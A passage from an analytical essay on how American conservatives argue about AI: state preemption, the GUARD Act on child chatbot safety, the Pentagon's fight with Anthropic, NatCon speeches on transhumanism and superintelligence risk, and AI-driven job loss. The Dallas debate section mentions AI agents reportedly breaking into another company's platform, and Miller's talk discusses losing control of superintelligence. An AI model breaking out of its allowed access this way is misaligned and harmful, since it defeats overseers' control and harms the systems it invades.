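Republican states were a harder problem for the administration. In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed a bill requiring developers of frontier models to publish their plans for public safety and child protection. White House officials told legislators in February that they opposed the bill and that no amendment could fix it, and it did not pass. In Florida, DeSantis insisted that an executive order could not override a state's laws and asked for an AI "bill of rights," which would have required parental consent for minors to use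 companion chatbots. The state senate passed a version, but the House, whose leaders wanted to leave AI policy to the federal government, did not pass it in the regular session. The order's supporters won in both states without going to court. Pressure within the party may have worked better than the order's legal tools, at least where Republicans held power.

The White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national standard in March 2026. Congress had not enacted one by early December, but members had introduced several bills on testing frontier models, and these took a different approach from the White House's.

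### What conservatives said for and against state laws

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, made the federalism argument to a conservative audience in The Fulcrum's *President Trump Should Put America's AI Interests First*. He wrote that states are supposed to be laboratories of democracy and that Republican legislatures in Florida and Texas were already doing sensible work. He blamed the order on Sacks and other technologists around Trump, and thought Sacks stood to gain from it personally, though he gave no details. On this view, preemption moves decisions from state capitals, where parents and local officials can get a hearing, to Washington, where the companies have the most influence.

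If Andreessen and Verdon are right to distrust central planners, fifty states trying different rules ought to be better than one national standard written by a few officials, which accelerationists should find awkward.

The usual reply is that an AI model is a national product. A state can experiment with speed limits on its own roads, but a company is unlikely to train a separate model for Colorado. The strictest large state, usually California, may therefore set the rule for everyone. This is the best conservative argument for preemption, because Texans would then live under rules made by legislators they can't vote for. The argument is strongest against laws on how developers build a model. It is weaker against laws such as a requirement that chatbots check the ages of users in Utah, which hardly affects users in Ohio.

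A similar distinction applies to the order's complaint about a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes." If state rules merely differ, a company can follow the strictest, which is a nuisance but possible. Compliance becomes impossible only when rules contradict each other, and the order contains no example of that. According to the order, start-ups suffer most, which is plausible for rules that apply to every business that uses AI. But California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk covers only developers that train the largest models, and few of those are start-ups.

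Many opponents of the moratorium were not defending federalism for its own sake. When Blackburn left the deal with Cruz, she said that Congress should first pass laws on children's safety and privacy that override state ones. She was willing to let federal protections replace Tennessee's, but not to lose Tennessee's without a replacement. A bargain is therefore possible in principle, and a national standard that satisfied some members of the July 2025 coalition could split it.

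Conservatives also bring up the companies' record on speech. They remember social media firms removing posts about Covid-19 and suspending Trump's accounts in 2021, and they expect chatbots to have more influence than social media because people ask them for answers. The America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded in 2021, argued in its *America First AI Agenda* (2025) that companies build preferences into models that then reach billions of users. It cited research that found political bias in model outputs, and also cited false statements that models had made about Blackburn and the activist Robby Starbuck. In Blackburn's case, a Google model had invented an accusation of rape. The institute wanted companies to publish the subjective judgments they build into models and to disclose any payment for how a model presents candidates.

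The false accusations did real harm, but they are weak evidence of bias because language models make up claims about people of every political persuasion. Tests of how models answer political questions are better evidence, though the results vary with the model and the wording of the questions. Conservatives who fear biased AI may still disagree about who should regulate it. Some may want Texas to have power over left-wing companies, while others may worry more about left-wing states and want Trump to take that power away. The executive order cites the risk of biased AI as an argument against state regulation, warning that Colorado's law might force models to give false results to avoid treating groups differently.

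Supporters of preemption also appeal to competition with China. The order states, "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." By the autumn of 2026, this had become the White House's "master rationale" for resisting any limits, according to *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026). Days before that paper was written, Trump had called AI risk a hoax and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The competition argument works only against laws that slow the development or use of capable models, so it does not apply to a ban on sexual conversations between chatbots and children.

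The America First Policy Institute shares the goal of beating China but adds that "we cannot become China," listing mass surveillance and censorship among the things to avoid. It rejects heavy regulation, which it compares to the rules that stalled nuclear power. It also rejects acceleration without guardrails, arguing that Americans will not adopt a technology they do not trust. By this reasoning, some regulation can help the United States compete with China, since a lead in AI is worth little if the public refuses to use it.

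### Children and the GUARD Act

The conservative case has its widest support on harm to children. Parents have sued chatbot makers after their children died by suicide. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, lost her 14-year-old son in 2024 after he spent months talking to a companion chatbot, a program designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. She testified in September 2025 at a Senate hearing that Hawley chaired. The next month, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act (Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue).

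The bill would do the following:

- ban AI companions for anyone under 18;
- require chatbots to verify users' ages;
- require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials;
- impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves or others.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026. Hawley told Fox News that it had survived a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" (*Hawley champions GUARD Act*). Seventeen senators from both parties had sponsored the bill by then, according to the law firm Covington, and it still needed a vote of the full Senate. Katie Britt, a Republican sponsor from Alabama, urged leaders of both parties to schedule one quickly, according to her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced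 out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), an announcement from the senator's office, describes children who died or hurt themselves "at the direction of AI chatbots." This claim is stronger than the evidence supports in most cases, because suicide usually has several causes and companies dispute their responsibility. But the case for banning companion chatbots for children does not depend on it. The chatbots reward a lonely teenager for staying in the conversation, nobody has shown that they benefit children much, and parents cannot supervise conversations held in a bedroom at night. Conservatives who normally leave choices to consumers can support a ban because they do not regard a child as an ordinary consumer.

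The burden falls mainly on adults. To keep minors out, companies would have to make every chatbot user prove their age, probably with an identity document or a face scan. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that civil liberties and privacy groups also find the bill's language too broad. Courts might accept some of the bill. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, but in 2011 it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors because children have free speech rights too. A rule against sexual content is closer to the Texas case, while a ban on all companion chatbots is closer to the California one.

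Agreement on child safety does little to settle the wider argument about technology companies' power. Techno-optimists can accept the GUARD Act because it leaves companies free to build whatever they like for adults. The December order similarly exempted child safety from its proposed national standard.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 conservatives had to decide what they thought of a company that used its power to refuse the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The contract terms had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills targets without a human decision. The Pentagon knew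 this when it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that existing law was not written for AI, which can assemble scattered and individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. "All lawful uses" might therefore include kinds of surveillance that Congress had never considered.

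Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would name Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might enable spying or sabotage, or it might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. Before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and announced that every federal agency would stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

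The America First Policy Institute supported the government. O’Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, summarized its argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Voters can hold a president and, through the president, the officials who run a war accountable. They cannot remove a chief executive.
2. A company that sells into the military and becomes essential to it gains leverage over military decisions.
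3. If the company can withhold its product or attach conditions, commanders cannot rely on it, whether or not it means any harm.
4. The government may therefore treat such conditions as a supply-chain risk.

This argument applies the populist complaint about technology companies to war. The institute's agenda had warned against mass surveillance, one of the two uses Anthropic refused, but its brief is consistent with that warning because it was about who should decide. The weak step in the argument is the last one. The first three steps give the Pentagon a good reason to buy from another company, which nobody disputed it had the right to do, but they do not justify barring contractors from using Claude for non-military work.

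AFPI was alone in filing a brief for the government in the appeals court, according to Thayer (2026) in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists many briefs for Anthropic, including several from the right and from the progress movement. The Foundation for American Innovation, the Institute for Progress, Roots of Progress and Dean Ball filed together. Hwang and Roland (2026), in *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, accepted that Congress had given the Pentagon substantial power over supply chains, but argued that the law defines supply-chain risk in technical terms that a contract dispute does not meet. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, a free-market group, argued that the supply-chain risk designation violated free speech and threatened the free market,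 according to the law firm BCLP. Lawyers from the Society for the Rule of Law, several of whom had served in Republican administrations, joined a brief that compared the designation to punishment without trial.

Fourteen Catholic theologians and ethicists defended the restrictions themselves, writing, "Those boundaries reflect caution, not defiance" (quoted in Crux, 2026). Zeale reported that they also invoked subsidiarity, arguing that mass surveillance would weaken local government and put the country on a path toward totalitarianism. Both groups of conservatives feared concentrated power, but they reached opposite conclusions because the institute was worried about a company that answers to no voter, while the theologians were worried about a state that could watch everyone.

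The courts also split. In August Judge Rita Lin of the district court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She found that the company could neither see how the military used Claude nor switch it off, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also thought the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, because invoking it would have meant that Anthropic was essential. The institute reasonably answers that a product can be both essential and risky, because dependence makes a supplier's conditions dangerous. But that answer does not account for Trump's language or the breadth of the ban, which are better evidence of retaliation than the threat is.

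Three Republican-appointed judges on the appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the parallel designation. The majority thought the restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Amodei had said much the same about autonomous weapons, and the same concern applies to every company's models. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers.

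Lin's ruling also remained in effect, so the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own supply chain but could not enforce the wider ban on contractors. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

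Some conservatives wanted neither the Pentagon nor AI companies to have the final say. The American Conservative recommended that the government keep any model it uses replaceable, which would remove a company's veto without punishing the company. This would not address the theologians' concern, because the replacement might have no limits at all. Axios (2026) reported that twenty religious leaders asked Congress in April to limit AI weapons by law. Pentagon policy already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but the leaders pointed out that the phrase is vague and that any defense secretary can change the policy without asking Congress.

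## Transhumanism at the 2025 National Conservatism Conference

About 1,200 people registered for the fifth NatCon, held in Washington from September 2 to 4, 2025, two months after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws. At earlier conferences, speakers had mainly discussed technology in terms of censorship, economic concentration and culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). This time many speakers discussed AI, and most of those distrusted the industry. On the last day, Trump hosted a dinner a few blocks away for two dozen technology leaders and sat next to Zuckerberg. WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI*, by Brad Littlejohn, contrasts that dinner with the mood of the speakers who discussed AI.

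Rachel Bovard, a conference organizer who works at the Conservative Partnership Institute, set the theme in the opening speech. She said that conservatism is about human dignity and flourishing, so "there is no such thing as a transhuman conservatism." She also told young men on the tech right who liked the idea of gene-edited babies to throw away their phones and "talk to more girls," The Daily Signal reported. Bovard excludes transhumanists from conservatism by definition, but a pronatalist who screens embryos can answer that he understands dignity differently. Two days later, Hawley tried to give an argument for excluding them.

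### Hawley on the common man

Hawley began with Gilgamesh, the king in a Mesopotamian epic who searches for a plant that restores youth. He finds it, a serpent eats it, and he goes home still mortal. Hawley took the moral to be that human dignity is bound up with frailty, because people are creatures and not gods. He then argued roughly as follows:

1. The American republic rests on two beliefs about the common man: that he has worth and that he should be free.
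2. Transhumanists want to escape the ordinary limits of body and mind. Farmers, builders and factory workers live by their bodies, so a movement that despises those limits also despises them.
3. Only a few people would direct this change or benefit from it, and they would rule everyone else.
4. AI, as companies now build it, gives those few people more power, and it takes away the work that makes other people independent.
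5. AI therefore serves transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe," and the republic cannot survive if it continues on this course.

The second step in Hawley's argument is the weakest, because doctors, for example, want to cure frailty without despising frail people. Hawley's main evidence was Julian Huxley, a biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. Huxley wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings," and Hawley took the few to be an elite that would control evolution. But Huxley was describing how few people yet understood humanity's place in the universe. Later in the essay he hoped that the species would transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity." Huxley led Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterward, so Hawley was right to call him a eugenicist, but Huxley's opinions are poor evidence of what AI engineers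 believe now.

The fourth step does not depend on the second. If AI concentrates power and removes jobs, the republic would be in danger even if engineers did not look down on farmers. This is the strongest part of the speech, and it is close to Lewis's argument that power over nature is power over other people. Transhumanism adds a motive, which explains why Hawley does not expect the technology companies to stop once they are rich enough.

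Hawley called this only one possible future and offered four sets of proposals:

- **Work.** Reserve most jobs for humans, including driving, making contracts and advising on critical medical treatment.
- **Data.** Give people property rights in specific kinds of data, make companies liable for using it, and repeal Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.
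- **Guardrails.** Require companies to report each time they replace a worker with a machine, let the government inspect frontier systems, and consider age checks for chatbots.
- **States.** Leave them free to regulate AI while Congress decides what to do.

Some of these proposals became bills. The reporting requirement led to a bill on jobs, and later that month Hawley and Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test advanced models. AI safety researchers had wanted such testing for years, mainly because they fear losing control of AI, a concern Hawley did not mention. He also did not mention that keeping machines from driving could lead to more deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and driverless cars would lower that number if they crash less often than human drivers.

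### Miller on superintelligence

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, discussed losing control of AI in his talk "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything," part of a panel called "AI and the American Soul." Miller is a conservative who is also active in the AI safety community. He published the text on the Effective Altruism Forum and urged its readers to look for allies on the right. He wrote that most AI safety advocates lean left and were neglecting the party that controlled the government.

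Miller began with the risk of extinction. He argued that engineers cannot read what a model has learned, and so have no idea how to make a superintelligence serve human interests. He said that most AI safety experts put the chance of doom at 20 percent or more, and that he put it well above 50 percent. Because he had noticed that many people seem unconcerned about extinction, he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived.

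| What superintelligence would ruin | Miller's reasoning | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Students already use AI to avoid learning, and AI tutors would teach children the values of Silicon Valley | Parents might choose among many tutors, including religious ones |
| Work | AI could learn any new job faster than people could retrain, so everyone would depend on welfare payments that might stop | It assumes that AI and robots will do every job well and cheaply |
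| Marriage | An AI partner would be so attentive and attractive that no human could compete | Many people want children, and a partner who could have chosen someone else |
| Religion | Secular developers would treat superintelligence as a god | Believers have no obvious reason to worship something merely because it is powerful |

Miller made the argument about work in terms his audience already used for immigration. He said superintelligent systems would enter through data centers, multiply, take jobs and never assimilate. He estimated that supporting everyone would cost $20 trillion a year and asked how long the companies would keep paying. Wynton Hall of Breitbart News, also on the panel, has a more conventional concern. The subtitle of his 2026 book *Code Red* describes a race between the left, the right and China to control AI.

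Miller wanted governments to stop all development of superintelligence through strict laws and treaties, and he wanted the public to treat its developers as evil. He answered the objection that China would build it anyway by arguing that the two countries were racing off a cliff, and that neither government would be tempted to cheat once both understood this.

That depends on how certain they are. Suppose a government would gain W from winning the race and lose L from extinction, both compared with a halt that everyone observes. If it thinks the chance of extinction is p, it will be tempted to cheat whenever

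(1 − p) × W > p × L

A government that saw a 50 percent chance of extinction from superintelligence would be tempted to race only if it valued winning more than it feared extinction. At 20 percent, the low end of Miller's range for experts, it would be tempted if it valued winning more than a quarter as much as it feared extinction. Miller's argument is sound for governments that think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Other governments would need inspections and penalties to deter them from racing, and Miller did call for aggressive enforcement.

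Miller also said that people who know more about AI generally think doom is more likely. A reader on the forum objected that many people who understand AI well work on building it, and that people who are already worried are more likely to study the risks. Miller narrowed the claim to people who know about AI safety, but this strengthens the second objection.

On LessWrong, *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI* excerpted The Verge's report on the conference. One commenter argued that many conservatives disliked AI mainly for having left-wing opinions, so a company could satisfy them with a right-wing chatbot that was no safer. The commenter added that much of the movement might change its mind if Trump told it to. Miller asked how many Trump supporters the commenter had talked to about AI safety. Another reader thought Miller was not typical of Trump supporters because he was already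 part of the AI safety community. The commenter's first objection applies to complaints about bias, but changing a chatbot's politics would not address Hawley's complaints about jobs and power.

### Sankar's defense of the builders

A few hours after the talk, Miller took the microphone at the end of another panel, "The Need for Heroism," and confronted Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir. Miller said that the AI industry "shares virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism." He called its members globalist, secular, liberal transhumanists who wanted mass unemployment and saw humanity as a "bootloader" (the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control) for superintelligence. The Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025) reprinted The Verge's account of the exchange.

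Sankar had just told the audience that technology founders were as heroic as the Founding Fathers. He considered AI a uniquely American phenomenon that could strengthen the country's ideals if guided well. Karp, his chief executive, made a similar case for an industry that serves the nation. According to Lonsdale's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar on Heretics, AI Weapons*, Sankar argues in his book *Mobilize* that the American industrial base is in crisis and that the country must revive it to prevent the next great-power war. A nationalist who accepts this should want more founders like those Sankar praised, even if they are eccentric.

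Miller's description fits Palantir poorly, since the company sells software to the military and its leaders defend the nation-state. He was also unfair about the term "bootloader", which Elon Musk made famous in 2014 by saying he hoped humans were not one. But Sankar's patriotism does not answer Miller's main point. Palantir relies largely on models that other companies train, so its leaders' values have little influence on what a superintelligence would do. A patriotic founder could also build something that eliminates jobs or nobody can control.

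The Verge reported that by the end of the conference nobody seemed to agree with Sankar. Michael Toscano, who co-wrote the First Things statement, thought that people who appealed to China were asking families to give up "a happier future for your children and grandchildren." He suggested that conservatives work with labor unions, which have long experience with technological change. Dean Ball, whom most of the audience might have expected to defend the industry, told another session that "a tiny error" could ruin the bright future he imagined. Littlejohn pointed out that a person can denounce an ideology, as Hawley did, or a business model without denouncing the technology. Miller was unusual in wanting to stop a technology altogether.

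### Bannon's "technofeudalism" and Allen's *Dark Aeon*

Steve Bannon closed the conference. He accepted that AI could have tremendous benefits but called it "a bottomless pit," with dangers nobody understands. He did not want Silicon Valley to make decisions for Americans, partly because he doubted its loyalty to the country. He said some people there thought of themselves as "a network and not really a country." He seems to have meant the "network state," the investor Balaji Srinivasan's proposal that online communities buy land and seek recognition as states.

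Bannon calls what he fears "technofeudalism," a term from the left. The economist Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, popularized it in a 2023 book. He argued that companies such as Amazon own the places where other people do business and charge them for access, as lords charged peasants to use their land. He also argued that users work for these companies without pay by producing data. Bannon adds the nationalist complaint that the new lords owe nothing to the country that made them rich. AI could make this arrangement harsher than medieval feudalism, because lords needed their peasants' labor, and the owners of machines that did all the work would not need workers.

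The critic Evgeny Morozov has objected that technology companies are ordinary capitalists, who invest heavily and compete with one another. AI companies do currently spend enormous sums trying to outdo their rivals, whereas a feudal lord could live on his rents. The term "technofeudalism" works better as a warning about what might happen if one or two companies won. Bannon is also hostile to China, and at the conference he called for the United States to cut its economic ties with it at once. His position shows that a China hawk can reject the argument that competition with China requires building AI quickly.

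Joe Allen, who covers transhumanism for Bannon's podcast, *War Room*, has developed the religious side of this argument. Gold's *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular* reports that Allen studied religion and science at Boston University and worked as a concert rigger until the pandemic shut down live events. His book *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* (2023) defines transhumanism as the merging of humankind with machines. Allen thinks this has already begun, with billions of people using smartphones, and will continue with implants that connect brains to AI. He argues that transhumanists have made technology a religion by treating it as the highest power. In March 2026 he told several hundred people at First Baptist Church in Dallas that the "tech elite" wanted to replace God. He objected less to modern technology than to the belief that AI knows better than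 people what is good and true.

Allen's definition is so broad that it becomes less useful. If everyone with a smartphone is taking part in transhumanism, the word no longer distinguishes ordinary phone users from people who hope to upload their minds. The religious argument is better because it objects to something specific, which is accepting AI as a moral authority. A Christian can hold that objection and still use AI to translate a letter.

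### Whether transhumanism is a fringe idea

Some conservatives thought the speakers had picked the wrong enemy. The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of ‘Transhumanism’ Paranoia* argued that transhumanism is a fringe idea, that rich men who want to live forever are mostly harmless, and that Trump's voters care about immigration and left-wing politics. It suggested that Hawley was using transhumanism the way conservatives once used communism, as a frightening enemy to build support for other policies, in his case favors to labor unions and limits on automation.

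The article also defended automation on nationalist grounds, arguing that the country would need fewer immigrants if robots picked fruit and AI wrote the code that companies now hire foreign programmers to write. This argument is good for jobs that few Americans want, but weaker for programming, because software that can replace a foreign programmer can also replace an American one. The article accepted rules on data security and child protection, and even basic regulation to stop machines from taking over. It disagreed with Hawley mainly about jobs and unions.

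Transhumanism can fairly be called "fringe" among the public, but the label is less accurate among the people who run AI companies. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 blog post called "The Merge" that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants, and that merging with machines was probably the best outcome for people. He later co-founded Merge Labs, which is developing ways to connect brains to computers. Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly to let people keep up with AI. Musk has also said that Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital life. In his interview with Douthat, Thiel hesitated before saying that he would prefer the human race to endure.

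Other leaders disagree, including Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and has called for a "humanist superintelligence" that stays under human control. Altman and Musk have presented merging largely as a way for people to avoid being left behind, which differs from the contempt for ordinary people that Hawley described. The evidence supports part of each side's case. Some of the most powerful people in AI take merging or succession seriously, so the idea matters more than its popularity suggests. But their statements do not show that companies are building AI so quickly because of this idea, since money and competition would be enough to explain the pace.

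The idea also has a place in mainstream Washington. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) listed Sankar and Ray Kurzweil as keynote speakers for its October gala. Kurzweil is an inventor best known for predicting that humans will merge with AI by 2045. The foundation had sponsored the First Things statement, which opposed radical life extension.

### The Dallas debate

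On September 9, 2026, Allen debated Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, in Dallas, shortly before Trump spoke at the Republicans' midterm convention across town. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) describes the audience as "a hard-right crowd" at Forum, an evening of debates on questions that divide the new right.

Allen called AI systems "algorithmic immigrants." He said that companies were training them in data centers to replace American workers, and that some had already "broken out and invaded other companies." He was referring to a break-in that July by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He compared a town's objection to a data center with an objection to a mosque, arguing that the people inside do not want the same future as their neighbors. He also said that Trump's AI-generated pictures of robot soldiers would make Americans wonder when the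 robots would turn on them.

Miller had made the same comparison with immigration a year earlier. It is accurate in one respect, since companies can add any number of AI workers without asking voters. But an AI system is a product with an owner, and a government can control it by regulating the owner. By counting the machines as immigrants, Allen also reversed The American Conservative's argument for replacing immigrants with machines. Because the comparison relies on listeners transferring their hostility toward Muslims and foreigners to software, it will persuade few people outside the hard right.

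Allen had a better argument about responsibility. He said prosecutors would charge a company's employees if they whispered to a child that he should kill himself, or followed people around collecting their secrets. He saw no reason to excuse the company because a machine did it. Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating ‘Algorithmic Immigrants’* pointed out that another of his examples, advising a wife that she could find a better husband, is legal for humans too, but that does not affect the more serious cases.

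Lonsdale replied that he was "obsessed with civil liberties" and that hostility to AI and surveillance was partly a "psyop from the left," or manipulation campaign. Blaming the left was hard to maintain against Bannon's ally. Lonsdale's claim about civil liberties is more defensible than it sounds. Palantir has long argued that its software protects privacy by limiting who can see data and recording who looks at it. Such records can expose an official who breaks the rules, but they do little to protect citizens if the rules allow mass surveillance.

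Semafor declared Allen the winner of the debate in its headline. Gizmodo, which was hostile to both men and had no reporter in the room, judged from the applause that the crowd was evenly split at first and favored Allen by the end. Applause from one audience is weak evidence about the right in general, particularly when the speaker also praised the writings of the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski. But it suggests that a founder of Palantir could no longer expect a friendly reception from young activists on the right.

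### National conservatives outside the United States

AI did not become the movement's main dispute. Reports on NatCon's October 2026 meeting in Jerusalem were about Israel. *The battle to keep the American right on Israel's side* (Green, 2026) described a fierce debate over young Republicans' disaffection with the country, and *NatCon's pro-Israel conference hides a deeper split on the Right* (Mohammadi, 2026) also focused on that division.

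The best example of a national conservative governing AI is Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, who spoke at the movement's 2020 conference in Rome. Meloni told the United Nations in 2023 that technology must serve people and that AI needed global rules. Two weeks after Hawley's speech, Italy's parliament passed her government's AI law. It requires parental consent for children under 14 to use AI, requires employers to tell workers when they use AI, and sets prison terms of one to five years for harmful deepfakes. It also provides for up to €1 billion of investment in AI and related technology. Meloni has therefore adopted several protections that American national conservatives want, while also calling for the kind of global governance that Thiel warns against.

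Other European nationalists are ambivalent about AI. The Patriots for Europe Foundation, linked to the European Parliament group of the same name that includes Hungary's Fidesz and France's National Rally, held two conferences on the subject in autumn 2025. At the first, described in the foundation's *The Risk of Missing Out* (2025), politicians discussed whether European Union regulation was holding the continent back. The second, described in its *Crypto, AI, Ethics* (2025), focused on the need for technology to fit Western values, national sovereignty and human dignity. European nationalists have a reason for ambivalence that Americans lack. Most leading AI companies are foreign, so a slow European industry could leave their countries dependent on American or Chinese systems whose values they cannot choose.

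## Job loss and the dignity of work

Italy's law requires employers to tell workers when they use AI, and Hawley wants American employers to report AI-related job losses to the government. On November 5, 2025, he and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), based on an idea from Hawley's NatCon speech. According to a statement from Sen. Warner's office (2025), Hawley said experts thought AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. Dario Amodei had given the same range that May. Unemployment was about 4 percent a year after the bill was introduced.

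### The reporting bill

Every publicly traded company and federal agency would have 30 days after each quarter to give the Labor Department four numbers:

- the people it laid off substantially because AI took over their work;
- the people it hired substantially because it adopted AI;
- the jobs that someone held in the previous quarter and that it has decided not to refill because of AI;
- the people it is retraining because of AI.

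The department would publish the data on the Bureau of Labor Statistics website within 60 days of the end of each quarter, and twice a year it would analyze the net effect on jobs. The labor secretary would decide which large private companies had to report. The bill went to the Senate's labor committee on the day Hawley introduced it. IFEBP's tracking page for the bill, *S 3108*, listed no further action as of December 2025, and Congress has not enacted it.

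The bill does not define "substantially," and it sets no penalty for a false report or a missing one. Companies would have to assess their own motives, and they have reasons to misreport them. An executive who hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI made them unnecessary, while one who replaced people with AI may prefer to blame the economy.

The count of unfilled jobs is the most useful of the four, because most of the evidence suggests that AI reduces hiring more than it causes layoffs. But the count covers only jobs that recently existed. If an insurer's business grew by a tenth and it used AI instead of hiring the 50 extra clerks it would once have needed, the insurer would have nothing to report.

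The bill rests on three claims that conservatives often treat as one, though someone can accept any of them and reject the others. The first is that AI will destroy jobs faster than people can move to new ones. The second is that work gives people a purpose that cash payments cannot replace. The third is that the loss of factory jobs to trade shows what happens to families and towns when jobs disappear.

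### Whether people can move fast enough

Ehrett writes in The New Atlantis about an investor who could name only replacements for call centers. Ehrett's concern is how soon displaced workers need new work. He thought of a single mother of three who loses her call-center job to such a product and "needs work now, because her kids need to eat now." She cannot wait for a basic income that might arrive around 2040, or spend hours using AI to write an app that nobody will download.

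One investor's poor answer is not evidence about the economy, and nobody in 1995 could have listed the jobs the internet would create, either. But the story illustrates a problem that the usual replies tend to leave out. New jobs may come too late for the people who lost the old ones, or go to somebody else.

Economists' standard reply is that the amount of work is not fixed. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Even within one occupation, employment can grow as machines make workers more productive, as it did for a time among bank tellers. The outcome depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. In the simplest case, where labor is the only cost and prices fall as fast as productivity rises,

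new employment / old employment = k^(e − 1)

Here k is how many times more each worker produces, and e is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If AI doubles what each worker can produce, employment rises by 41 percent when e is 1.5 and falls by 29 percent when e is 0.5. Software may well fit the first case. Call centers probably fit the second, since customers don't have more billing problems when calls become cheaper to answer. The formula applies only if people still do part of the work. If AI answers every call, extra demand creates no call-answering jobs for people.

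Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, that AI cannot take most people's jobs. In his view, health care, education, housing and government make up a large and growing part of the economy, and regulation keeps technology from changing them much. He may be right, but the argument is awkward for an accelerationist because it means that the rules he wants to remove are what protect the jobs.

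Oren Cass founded American Compass, a think tank that wants conservative economics to put workers first. In 2018 he argued in City Journal that factory productivity had grown no faster while factory jobs were disappearing than in the decades after the Second World War, when factories kept hiring. Jobs fell, he argued, because output no longer grew as fast as productivity. On this view, rising productivity is how workers get raises, and conservatives should worry about weak investment and bad trade policy before robots. The argument is persuasive about the past, but it is less reassuring if AI learns the new jobs as quickly as it learned the old ones.

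Forecasters mostly expect disruption without mass unemployment. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that the United States could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. It also estimates that about 11 million workers (range 6 million to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations. Only about one in seven could move into a growing job with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential. These figures are evidence against the fear that work will run out, but they support the narrower claim that people will struggle to change occupations.

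Call-center workers are typical of the people whose jobs AI could take. In testimony for the Senate labor committee, Heck described customer service, bookkeeping and secretarial jobs as "gateway" jobs, from which people in low-paid work move up to something better. Much of this work follows rules, so AI can do it, and workers who lose these jobs also lose their way into better ones.

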